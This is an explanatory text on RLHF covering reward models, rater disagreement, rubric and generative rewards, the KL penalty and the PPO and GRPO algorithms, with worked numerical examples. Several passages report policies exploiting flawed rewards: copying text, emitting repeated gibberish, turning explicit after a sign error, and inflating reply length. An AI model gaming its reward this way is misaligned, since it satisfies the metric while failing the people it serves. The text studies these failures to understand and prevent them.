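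This does not explain why raters preferred copied text to human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that some raters were checking mainly for copying, which is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. The reward model learned this preference from the raters' choices, and reinforcement learning then pushed the summarization model toward copying. The main comparisons could not reveal the problem because the same pool of contractors supplied both the training labels and the final evaluations.

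Online collection made poor labels harder to catch because the system needed labels quickly. By the time it identified a poor rater, some of that person's answers had already been used to train the reward model. The researchers recommended working in batches, which meant collecting labels, training the reward model, training the policy against it, and then repeating the process with samples from the new policy.

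### Better labels and longer rankings

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) followed that advice on Reddit summaries, with larger models and 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries. The researchers gave raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work. Raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019, because random guessing between two options gives 50%, but the gap between researchers and raters had closed.

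This time, people had better reasons for preferring the model's summaries to human ones. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with human feedback in 61% of comparisons, but those of a model ten times larger, trained only by imitation, in 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy did better than both. Some of its advantage came from writing longer summaries, but after adjusting for length, people still preferred its summaries about 65% of the time.

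OpenAI then moved from pairs to rankings. For InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), raters ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt. Ranking nine replies yields 36 pairs, far more than a person could compare separately in the same time. But the pairs overlap, so when the researchers shuffled them all into one dataset, each reply appeared in many separate updates and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. To fix this, they put all the pairs from one prompt into the same update and averaged their losses. This also saves computation, since the model scores each reply only once.

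### Accuracy and calibration

The basic test of a reward model is its accuracy on comparisons kept out of training, meaning how often it gives the higher score to the reply the person chose. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the reward model's size raised it by about 1.8.

A reward model's accuracy at predicting raters' choices cannot reach 100% when the raters disagree. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every rater has the same probability of choosing a given reply, even a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match an individual rater at most about 84% of the time.

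Stiennon and colleagues also tested for specific weaknesses that an average can hide. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, their larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. They also asked raters to improve summaries with small edits. The reward model scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84% of the time. But the model had learned to overvalue length, and when the edit shortened the summary, it scored the edited version higher only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people.

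A reward model can also be checked for calibration, which is whether its predicted probabilities match how often it is right. Anthropic's researchers measured this by grouping pairs of replies by the gap between their scores and checking the accuracy in each group. With a gap of 1, a calibrated model should be right 73% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports very good calibration for models trained only on judgements of helpfulness. Models also trained on judgements of harmlessness were slightly under-confident, meaning they were right more often than their scores implied.

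Good calibration also implies diminishing returns from training. Raising a reply's lead over an alternative from 0 to 1 increases the share of people who prefer it from 50% to 73%, but raising the lead from 3 to 4 increases that share only from 95% to 98%. These checks apply only to text like the training data, so a well-calibrated reward model can still be badly wrong if the policy moves away from such text.

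### When raters disagree

The Bradley-Terry loss places all responses on a single scale. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the scores in each pair differ by about 1. A and C then differ by about 2, so the model must predict that 88% prefer A to C. But real preferences can form cycles, which no set of scores can reproduce. Someone might prefer A to B for its warmth, B to C for its accuracy, and C to A because it is shorter.

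The loss also treats raters as interchangeable. Suppose raters compare a sympathetic reply to someone who has failed a driving test with one that gives practical advice. If half want sympathy and half want advice, the replies get the same score, just as they would if no rater could tell the replies apart. If 73% choose sympathy, the sympathetic reply scores higher, whether every rater is unsure or 27% firmly want advice. Training on that score then pushes the policy towards the majority's choice for everyone.

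Some remedies treat disagreement as error. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right answer is. This limits the effect of a careless click. If the reward model scores one clip 5 points higher and the rater picks the other, the loss is about 2.9 instead of the usual 5.0. They also let people declare a tie, which counted as half a vote for each clip, and discarded pairs that people said they could not compare.

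Developers can also choose and train their raters for consistency. OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. This produces cleaner data, but partly by narrowing the range of people whose judgement counts. Stiennon and colleagues accepted this for summaries, where their own view of quality was the standard. They argued that on contested questions, the people affected should help define good behaviour and do some of the labelling.

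Ziegler and colleagues suggested that raters could describe a fault or propose a correction instead of choosing the best of several flawed summaries. Two people may disagree about which summary is best, yet each may accept that the other has found a real problem. Lambert lists as an open question whether disagreement is noise to remove or information to keep. He also asks whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values.

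### Comparisons from language models

Human comparisons are expensive. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract as costing about $500,000 and delivering data over six weeks, with much of the early data likely to be wasted. There was no alternative in the early years of RLHF, but once models reached roughly the level of GPT-4, they could judge replies consistently enough to supply many of the comparisons. UltraFeedback was an early and influential dataset of model judgments. Its users typically paired the highest-rated of several replies to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

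The structure of some tasks determines which reply is better. For a mathematics problem, a correct solution can be the chosen reply and an incorrect one the rejected reply. A developer can also ask a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", ask again without that condition, and use the second poem as the rejected reply to the first request.

None of this changes the loss, and reward models that output a single score remain in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, ends with reinforcement learning against a publicly available reward model with 8 billion parameters. It uses 75,815 prompts from a well-known set of human comparisons but not the human choices, because the reward model scores the policy's new replies. It also subtracts a penalty for length, the weakness that Stiennon and colleagues found in 2020.

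### Reward models that reason in text

A newer kind of reward model writes out an assessment before giving its verdict. *RRC* (2026) calls these generative reward models, as distinct from models that output only a score. Many start from a model that can already reason in text, and developers train them with reinforcement learning to reach the same verdicts as people. The developer then needs a way to convert a verdict such as "A is better" into a reward. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses a tournament that eliminates a reply after two losses, and bases each reply's reward on its final rank among the replies to the same prompt.

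Written reasons let people check whether a reward model's verdict rests on anything sensible. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who froze during a presentation. One reply offers comfort and some advice in bullet points, and the other is a cold paragraph about anxiety and the amygdala. A reward model correctly picks the first reply, but its stated reason is that bullet points are easy to scan. A policy trained on such verdicts may learn to write bullet points rather than to offer comfort.

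Lai and colleagues found that generative reward models often choose the right reply for unsound reasons. They tested two, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. Both chose the right reply about 74% of the time, but Qwen3-14B gave unsound reasons for 40% of its correct choices and RRM-32B for 59%. The researchers then used each model to train the same policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. However, the policy's results on tests of reasoning, coding and conversation kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B.

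Ordinary training, which rewards a reward model only for correct verdicts, can make its reasons less sound. When the researchers trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons rose from 40% to 47%. That share fell to 29% when they also required the reasons to match a reference explanation. A policy trained with this second reward model averaged 61.7 across eight tests, compared with 59.4 for a policy trained with the verdict-only one and 53.9 before any of this training.

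### Written rubrics

Another approach is to spell out what a good reply should contain. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a rubric divides quality into explicit criteria, a language model judges each one, and software combines the results into a single reward. In the driving test example, a rubric might give 0.5 for acknowledging the user's disappointment, 0.3 for inviting them to say more and 0.2 for not lecturing. "Sorry to hear that. What went wrong?" would earn 1, and "OK." would earn 0.2.

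This is close to the reward that Li and colleagues wrote by hand in 2016, which was also a weighted sum. But a language model can now judge criteria like sympathy, which nobody could put into a formula, and the criteria can change with every prompt. The reward still depends on how well the model applies them.

People may help write the rubric, but do not have to. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) cites work with rubrics from experts, from language models and from pairwise comparisons. *PaTaRM* (2025) uses preference pairs to train a reward model that applies rubrics specific to each task. Policies trained with PaTaRM followed instructions better than those trained with a conventional Skywork reward model, although PaTaRM itself had not been trained on instruction-following tasks.

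Rubrics are most useful where no program can check the answer, as in most conversation. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a system that used verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open questions. The combination worked better than either alone.

### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

Training a policy is expensive, so developers would like to choose a reward model by benchmark before training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of them real user requests that had not appeared in earlier tests. For most prompts, the reward model has to give the highest score to the one good reply out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. Five groups of prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on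 topic. A sixth group contains questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these, a good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one correct answer, such as red, over another, such as green.

Malik and colleagues compared reward models' benchmark scores with their performance in two uses. One was best-of-N sampling, which generates several replies and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the policy unchanged. Yi and colleagues had done much the same with 15 candidates. Malik and colleagues used 16 candidates per prompt and found that, across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the chosen replies.

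The benchmark was much less informative for the other method, PPO. The researchers trained the same policy with 17 reward models. Very weak ones gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped, and these had either started from a different language model than the policy or been trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

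Best-of-N sampling uses the reward model only to rank replies from a fixed policy, which is also what the benchmark tests. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, shifts the policy toward replies that score highly, so a rare error can become common.

Other studies support the warning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse policies. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a reward model's resistance to exploitation by the policy mattered more than its RewardBench score. Policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise their reward by writing longer replies, while reply length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model.

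More specific tests may better predict how policies trained with a reward model will behave. *RM-Bench* (2024) includes hard pairs in which the better reply has the less attractive style. Reward models that scored well on these pairs produced policies that relied less on length and formatting. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model can follow the preferences of individual users. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of 0.37 with the ranking of the policies they produced through PPO, which is weak but higher than the 0.03 and 0.14 for two earlier personalised benchmarks.

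Lai and colleagues report the strongest correlations. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.38 with the quality of the trained policy. When they counted a verdict as correct only if the reasons were also sound, the correlation rose to 0.92. This result comes from a small number of reward models, all used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. It also depends heavily on another model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and judged whether each reward model's reasons matched them.

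## Why penalise distance from the original model?

A reward model can be badly wrong on text unlike its training data, which is one reason most RLHF methods subtract a KL penalty from the reward. For a single prompt, training then seeks the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is a reply drawn from the policy, r(y) is its reward and π_ref is the reference model. At β = 0 only the reward counts, and as β grows the best policy approaches the reference model.

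### The best policy under the penalty

This objective has an exact solution:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

Each reply's new probability is its probability under the reference model times exp(reward/β), divided by Z, the sum of these products over all replies, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Lambert gives a short proof. Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = β · [ ln π\*(y) − ln π_ref(y) + ln Z ]. When this replaces r(y) in the objective, the terms with π_ref cancel, which leaves

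J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero if π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* scores higher than every other policy.

Suppose the user who failed a driving test can get one of three replies. The reference model gives "OK." a probability of 0.70, "Sorry to hear that." 0.25 and "Sorry to hear that. What went wrong?" 0.05. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1, multiplying each probability by exp(reward) gives 0.70, 0.68 and 1.00. Dividing these by their sum, 2.38, gives new probabilities of 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42.

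| Policy | "OK." | "Sorry to hear that." | "Sorry to hear that. What went wrong?" | Expected reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 4 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 2.74 | 2.37 |
| Optimum at β = 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 3.00 | 2.98 |

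At β = 1, a policy that always asked what went wrong would earn the full reward of 3. But its KL divergence would be ln 20, or just under 3 nats, so the penalty would cancel almost all of the reward. The unchanged policy would score higher, at 0.40.

Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A value of β therefore means little unless the scale of the rewards is known. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt has no effect, because it multiplies both exp(reward/β) and Z by the same factor, which cancels. This suits reward models trained on comparisons, whose scores have no natural zero.

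The formula also shows how strongly training amplifies raters' preferences. In the Bradley-Terry model, if 73% of people prefer one reply to another, their scores differ by 1. At β = 1, the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds between the two replies by 73/27, or about 2.7. At β = 0.25, it multiplies them by about 55. If the reference model gives the two replies equal probability, the policy then chooses the preferred one over the other about 98% of the time, though only 73% of people prefer it.

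### What the penalty protects

The most visible benefit of the KL penalty is fluency. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy on a product-review classifier's scores without the penalty, it continued three different book passages with the same string: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated the policy's output 99.97% positive on average.

Ziegler and colleagues also tried keeping only the entropy part of the penalty. The output became more varied but was still gibberish, with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly". Readable text therefore depended on the comparison with the reference model.

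Fluent text can still be bad. In one overnight run, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward while the training still favoured natural language. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers discovered the problem only after the run had finished.

The penalty also keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Stiennon and colleagues give this as one of its two purposes; the other is to stop the policy from collapsing into a single kind of output. The safeguard is indirect, because the reward model can still wrongly score a reply that is likely under the reference model. A developer can also update the reward model as the policy changes. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human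 Feedback* (2025), a better choice of β improved the policy's score from a second reward model, used in place of human judgement, but correcting the first reward model for the policy's shift improved it more.

Moving further from the original model may also cause a model to lose skills that the new training does not cover. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) in which models that had moved further in KL divergence forgot more of their earlier tasks (R² = 0.96). This is a reason to monitor the distance, but it does not show that a penalty is necessary. Even without one, models trained with reinforcement learning tended to stay closer to the original than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning adjusts replies that the model already produces.

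### From control theory to language models

The penalty comes from control theory, the study of how to steer systems such as robots. In the mid-2000s, Emanuel Todorov introduced a class of control problems with two costs, one for ending up in bad states and one for moving the system away from how it would behave if left alone. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) expressed the second cost as a KL divergence in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*. The optimal controller takes the probability each course of events would have without control, multiplies it by exp(−cost) and renormalises. This is the same formula as above, with costs in place of rewards.

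Kappen and colleagues illustrated KL control with a tower of four blocks on a ring of four positions. The goal was to move the tower to the opposite position, one block at a time. Left and right are equally good first moves, so the optimal controller gives them equal probability. It assigns zero probability to taking a block from an empty position, because impossible moves have zero probability in the uncontrolled system.

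In these problems, the reference point was the behaviour of the uncontrolled system. Some reinforcement learning methods instead penalised distance from the policy's previous version, or from a uniform choice among all actions. Earlier work, including a 2016 dialogue paper by Li and colleagues, had started reinforcement learning from a pretrained model, but nothing stopped training from overwriting what the model had learned. *Sequence Tutor*, by Jaques and colleagues, introduced the use of a model trained on data as the reference, keeping a frozen copy and penalising departures from it.

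Their main test was on melodies. A network trained on 30,000 songs repeated itself so much that 63% of its notes belonged to excessively repeated passages. The researchers wrote a reward based on rules of music theory, such as staying in key, and training with it almost eliminated the repetition. But a model trained on the rules alone drifted so far that its notes had a typical probability of 0.026 under the original network, about the same as choosing randomly among the 38 possible actions. The versions that used the frozen copy stayed closer to the original, and listeners rated their melodies significantly higher than the original network's.

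*Sequence Tutor* tested the penalty only on melodies and molecules, although Lambert cites it as the first use on dialogue agents. Jaques and colleagues first applied the penalty to dialogue in their 2019 work on Way Off-Policy learning. Later that year, Ziegler and colleagues wrote that they were following both papers.

Ziegler and colleagues kept the same objective as Jaques and colleagues, but used the penalty to prevent a different error. Jaques and colleagues needed the policy to stay near the replies in their recordings. Ziegler and colleagues generated new text throughout training, and the penalty kept the policy near text that the reward model could score accurately.

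### Holding the policy at a chosen distance

Ziegler and colleagues found that training runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target for the KL divergence and adjusted β as training went on:

error = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

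new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · error)

If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 11, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 15 nats the error would be 0.5, but the limit reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%, the most it can change in one step. Thirty-five such steps in a row would double β. If the policy is closer than the target, β falls in the same way.

The targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive continuations and 10 nats for positive ones. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so 10 nats is about 0.42 nats per token. The policy therefore made each token it chose about 1.5 times as likely as the reference model did, on a geometric average, which multiplies to a factor of about 22,000 over a whole continuation. The same shift per token would give a much larger total for a long reply, so a target in nats is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the text. For summaries, the researchers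 used a fixed β of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

They also plotted reward against KL divergence for the review classifier. Because they knew this reward exactly, they could estimate the highest possible reward at a given KL divergence. To do this, they sampled many continuations from the reference model, weighted each by exp(r/β) and averaged the rewards.

Such a curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. In the driving-test example, the first 0.68 nats add 1.15 to the expected reward, while the next 2.30 nats add only 1.45. The slope at any point is the β for which that point is the optimum, because β is the penalty per nat and the optimum lies where one more nat would add only β of extra reward.

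The trained policies earned more reward as Ziegler and colleagues let them move further from the reference model, but the text became less natural. After two million continuations, the policies were still well short of the best possible reward for their distance, although longer training closed most of the gap. The formula for the optimum therefore gives a limit that a training run may not reach. The researchers could not estimate this limit at large distances, because the continuations that would contribute most to it almost never appear in samples from the reference model.

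### The penalty as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, 2022) interpret the optimum as the result of applying Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies each possibility's prior probability by a measure of how well it fits the evidence, then renormalises to get a posterior probability. Here the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the measure of fit and π\* is the posterior. In the driving-test example at β = 1, the high reward for "What went wrong?" raises its probability from a prior of 5% to a posterior of 42%.

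Maximising the penalised reward minimises KL(π ‖ π\*), as the proof above shows. Statisticians call this variational inference, which means approximating a posterior by the closest distribution that a given model can represent. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) points out that the mathematics was already known in control theory and is the same as the basic justification for variational inference.

The Bayesian view explains why training without a penalty destroys variety. If the only goal is to maximise expected reward, putting any probability on a second-best reply lowers it, so the best policy gives the top-scoring reply every time. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward were perfect and the policy could try every possible reply. With the penalty, the policy is instead trained to match a whole distribution over replies.

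Preserving a distribution over replies may not always be desirable. If one reply is the best, an assistant could reasonably give it every time, and a developer who wants variety could reward variety directly. Korbak and colleagues argue that a model's spread of probabilities shows how uncertain it is, and that its single most likely output is often poor. These are good reasons to keep a distribution, but not necessarily the reference model's. The case for staying close to the reference model is strongest when the reward is unreliable.

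The Bayesian view is useful in practice because it separates the choice of target from the method of reaching it. For example, a developer could reach the optimum in the driving-test example without reinforcement learning by sampling replies from the reference model and discarding some at random. At β = 1, the developer would keep every "What went wrong?", about 14% of the replies that say only "Sorry to hear that." and 5% of the "OK."s. Only 12% of all samples would remain, but they would have exactly the optimum's proportions of 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29 respectively.

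The target can also encode a strict rule. To stop a chatbot from swearing, a developer can set the probability of every reply with a swear word to zero and scale up the rest, which keeps their relative probabilities unchanged.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that matching a target distribution explains the success of RLHF better than maximising reward does. Their evidence is that reinforcement learning degenerates without the KL penalty, whereas a method called generative distributional control gets results comparable to those of RLHF by matching a target distribution in a way that is not equivalent to reinforcement learning. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak shows that RLHF is a special case of distribution matching.

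The authors acknowledge that their account offers little help in choosing β. It also did not explain a finding by Anthropic's researchers that the reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training. Part of the explanation is that, if the rewards of the reference model's replies follow a bell curve, the optimal policy's reward rises exactly with the square root of its KL divergence as β decreases. But a training run need not pass through these optimal policies.

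This gap between the ideal and the actual policy limits the Bayesian interpretation more generally. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that KL-penalised training is equivalent to Bayesian inference only once it has converged. In practice, an explicit penalty often made little difference compared with stopping training at a given KL divergence, and stopping early does not produce the Bayesian posterior.

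### The direction of the divergence

RLHF normally uses reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages over the policy's replies and is large when the reference model would rarely produce them. Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's replies and is large when the policy rarely produces replies that the reference model often produces.

With a reverse KL penalty, the optimal policy never produces a reply that has zero probability under the reference model. The formula for the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability by exp(r/β), so the result is zero however high the reward is. A policy that did produce such a reply would have an infinite penalty.

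Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, but a very low probability has a similar effect in practice. If the reference model gives a reply a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, a policy that always produced it would have a KL divergence of 115 nats, and training would almost certainly never sample it. *SAGE* (2026) describes this as the downside of the penalty's stability, since exploration stays within what the reference model already does. It is also a reason to do supervised fine-tuning first, so that good replies are reasonably likely when reinforcement learning begins.

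Forward KL leads to a different optimum, which *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives:

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / ( λ − r(y) )

The constant λ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the driving-test example, the two directions compare as follows.

| Penalty | "OK." | "Sorry to hear that." | "Sorry to hear that. What went wrong?" |
|---|---|---|---|
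| Reverse KL, β = 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Forward KL, β = 1 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| Forward KL, β = 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.91 |

Suppose the example also includes a string of gibberish that the reference model never writes but the reward model scores at 8. The best policy never produces it under reverse KL, but produces it 87% of the time under forward KL with β = 1. Forward KL weights each reply by its probability under the reference model, so the gibberish adds nothing to the penalty directly. Reverse KL is therefore better suited to keeping text fluent and within the reward model's range.

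It is less clear which direction of KL gives more varied replies. Textbooks describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking", meaning it settles on one cluster of likely outcomes, and forward KL as "mass-covering", meaning it spreads over all of them. In the table, however, forward KL puts more probability on the top reply than reverse KL does at β = 1. GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the rule of thumb is misleading here because the penalty also determines the target distribution. The rewards, the reference model and β all shape that target, and with a weak penalty both directions usually concentrate it on few replies.

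A reverse KL penalty can still allow collapse, because it can leave a reply with only a tiny probability. At β = 0.25, "OK." keeps a probability of about one in 12,000, so users would hardly ever see it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, but it proves only that the optimum gives every reply some probability if the reference model does.

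The penalty also does not restore variety among equally good replies. If two replies have the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the ratio between their reference probabilities, for any β and either direction of the divergence. If the reference model gives one correct answer five times as often as another, the optimal policy does too. GX-Chen and colleagues modify the objective so that all high-reward answers become equally likely, and report that this works with either direction.

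*Beyond Mode Collapse* instead attributes the loss of variety to the mode-seeking behaviour of reverse KL, and trains the policy with an approximation of forward KL. The two explanations partly concern different divergences. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the target itself can be narrow, while *Beyond Mode Collapse* changes how the policy approaches its target. Both problems can occur together. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when a network cannot represent the target exactly, a small β favours the policy that gives more correct answers, even if that policy has lost most of the reference model's variety.

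Less variety is sometimes acceptable. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL worked better than forward KL for training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the output more varied than the problems required. Conversation usually allows many good replies, so this result may not carry over to dialogue.

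## Which algorithms optimise the penalised reward?

Developers cannot apply the formula for the best policy directly, because Z sums over every possible reply. The 20,000-word vocabulary of the 2019 chatbots allows about 10⁴³ ten-word replies. Developers instead start from the reference model and improve it step by step. The standard algorithm for this is PPO, and most alternatives leave out some of its parts.

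### One training step of PPO

PPO depends on many small implementation choices. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues documented more than 20 of them in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) while reproducing the summarisation experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, which follow the same steps as training a chat model.

The policy first writes replies to a batch of prompts, 512 in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. The reward model scores each reply at its last token, an end-of-text marker. It also produces scores at earlier tokens, but these are meaningless because its training used only the last one. A reply that reaches the length limit has no end marker and so no valid score. Huang and colleagues gave such replies a fixed score of −1, which also encouraged the policy to finish within the limit.

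The software then subtracts the KL penalty token by token. Each token's reward is −β times the difference between its log probabilities under the policy and the reference model, and the last token also gets the reward model's score. The table shows the calculation for one reply to the user who failed a driving test, with β = 0.1, a score of 1.5 and, for brevity, each phrase counted as one token.

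| Token | Probability under the policy | Probability under the reference model | Reward | Predicted reward to come | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.09 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| "to hear that." | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.25 |
| "What went wrong?" | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.14 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| End marker | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 0.10 |

The predictions come from a value model, another network that developers usually initialise as a copy of the reward model. Before each token, it predicts the total remaining reward, including penalties.

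The advantage measures how much better than expected the outcome was after a token. For "Sorry", the simplest estimate is the token's own reward plus the change in the value model's prediction, −0.09 + 1.10 − 0.80 = 0.21. This estimate is only as good as the value model. At the other extreme, the estimate uses the rewards that actually followed. The whole reply received a total reward of 1.28, which is 0.48 more than the 0.80 the value model predicted at the start. This estimate does not rely on the later predictions, but it is affected by the random sampling of every later token.

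PPO usually blends the two with generalised advantage estimation. This method adds up the one-step estimates for the current token and all later ones, after multiplying each later estimate by a factor λ once for every step it lies beyond the current token. With λ = 0.95, the value Huang and colleagues used, the advantage of "Sorry" is 0.44.

The algorithm then adjusts the policy to maximise the average over all tokens of

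min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ), where ρ = π(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

A is the advantage, and π_old is the policy that generated the batch. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. "Sorry" had a probability of 0.50 when the reply was generated, and its advantage is positive. With ε = 0.2, training raises that probability until it reaches 0.60, where the objective becomes flat and the token no longer contributes to the gradient. If the advantage were negative, the objective would become flat when the probability fell to 0.40.

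Taking the minimum matters when an update has moved a probability the wrong way. If "Sorry" had fallen to 0.35, clipping alone would make the objective flat there too. The minimum keeps the unclipped term, so training can bring the probability back up.

Clipping is useful because generating replies is slow, so developers use each batch more than once. Huang and colleagues made four passes over each batch. They had to switch off dropout to keep the ratios accurate, because it would have changed the probabilities at random between passes. On the first pass the ratio is exactly 1, and PPO behaves like an ordinary policy gradient method. During the same updates, the value model learns to predict the rewards that the replies received. The policy then generates a new batch and the cycle repeats, about 1,950 times in a run of a million replies.

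### Clipping is not the KL penalty

Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain changes to the policy, but clipping compares it with the version that generated the current batch, while the penalty compares it with the frozen reference model. *Back to Basics* (2024) explicitly notes that PPO's "old" policy is not the reference model.

Clipping limits how much a token's probability changes in one batch, but not the total change over several. The probability of "Sorry", for example, can rise from 0.50 to 0.60 in one batch, to 0.72 in the next and to 0.86 in the third without leaving the clipping range. Even the limit within a batch is not strict, because updates for other tokens change the same network and can push a probability past the range. The KL penalty allows a large change in a single batch if the extra reward outweighs the penalty, but it continues to penalise the model's whole distance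 from the reference model in later batches.

Some of the confusion comes from a second version of PPO, which replaces clipping with a KL penalty against the previous policy. In RLHF, that version has two KL terms, one against the previous policy and one against the fixed reference policy.

Using both clipping and the KL penalty does not guarantee that the policy stays close to the reference model. Two of Huang and colleagues' runs with a 1-billion-parameter model, with ε at 0.2 and β at 0.05, ended with KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats. At that β, the penalty for 85 nats is only about 4 points of reward, and the policy had learned to produce text that gained more reward than that, containing long strings of words run together without spaces. GPT-3.5 judged these models' summaries better than human ones less than 20% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the best 6.9-billion-parameter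 model.

Most current implementations keep β fixed, according to Lambert, whereas Ziegler and colleagues adjusted it to reach a target KL divergence. The best value depends on the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found that lowering β from 0.05 to 0.0325 improved policies trained with 70-billion-parameter reward models, but not those trained with smaller ones. This may be because a more reliable reward model needs a weaker penalty, although a difference in the scale of the scores could have the same effect.

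### Replacing the value model with a group average

The value model is as large as a reward model and has to be trained during the run. In 2024, DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does not use one. Lambert gives two reasons for preferring this: it saves memory, and researchers have not established how best to train a value model from a language model.

GRPO has the policy write several replies to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average:

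advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four replies score 0, 0, 1 and 3, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.22, so GRPO gives them advantages of −0.82, −0.82, 0 and 1.63. It applies the same advantage to every token in a reply, whereas PPO tries to judge tokens separately, and then uses PPO's clipped update. If a reply opens well and ends badly, GRPO lowers the probability of the opening along with the rest, and only other replies with the same opening can correct this. GRPO uses less memory than PPO but tends to need more replies per prompt.

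Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify differences that mean little. If the four scores were 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, the last reply would get an advantage of 1.73, more than the reply that led by 2 points in the first group. A gap of 0.1 in a reward model's scores means that only about 52% of people would prefer the higher-scoring reply. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. Lambert points out that this has a drawback for problems with checkable answers, where a group with a single correct reply also has a low standard deviation and may be the most informative.

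Standard GRPO also averages the loss over the tokens of each reply, so each token has more weight in a short reply than in a long one. Training therefore discourages a long, poor reply less per token than a short, poor one.

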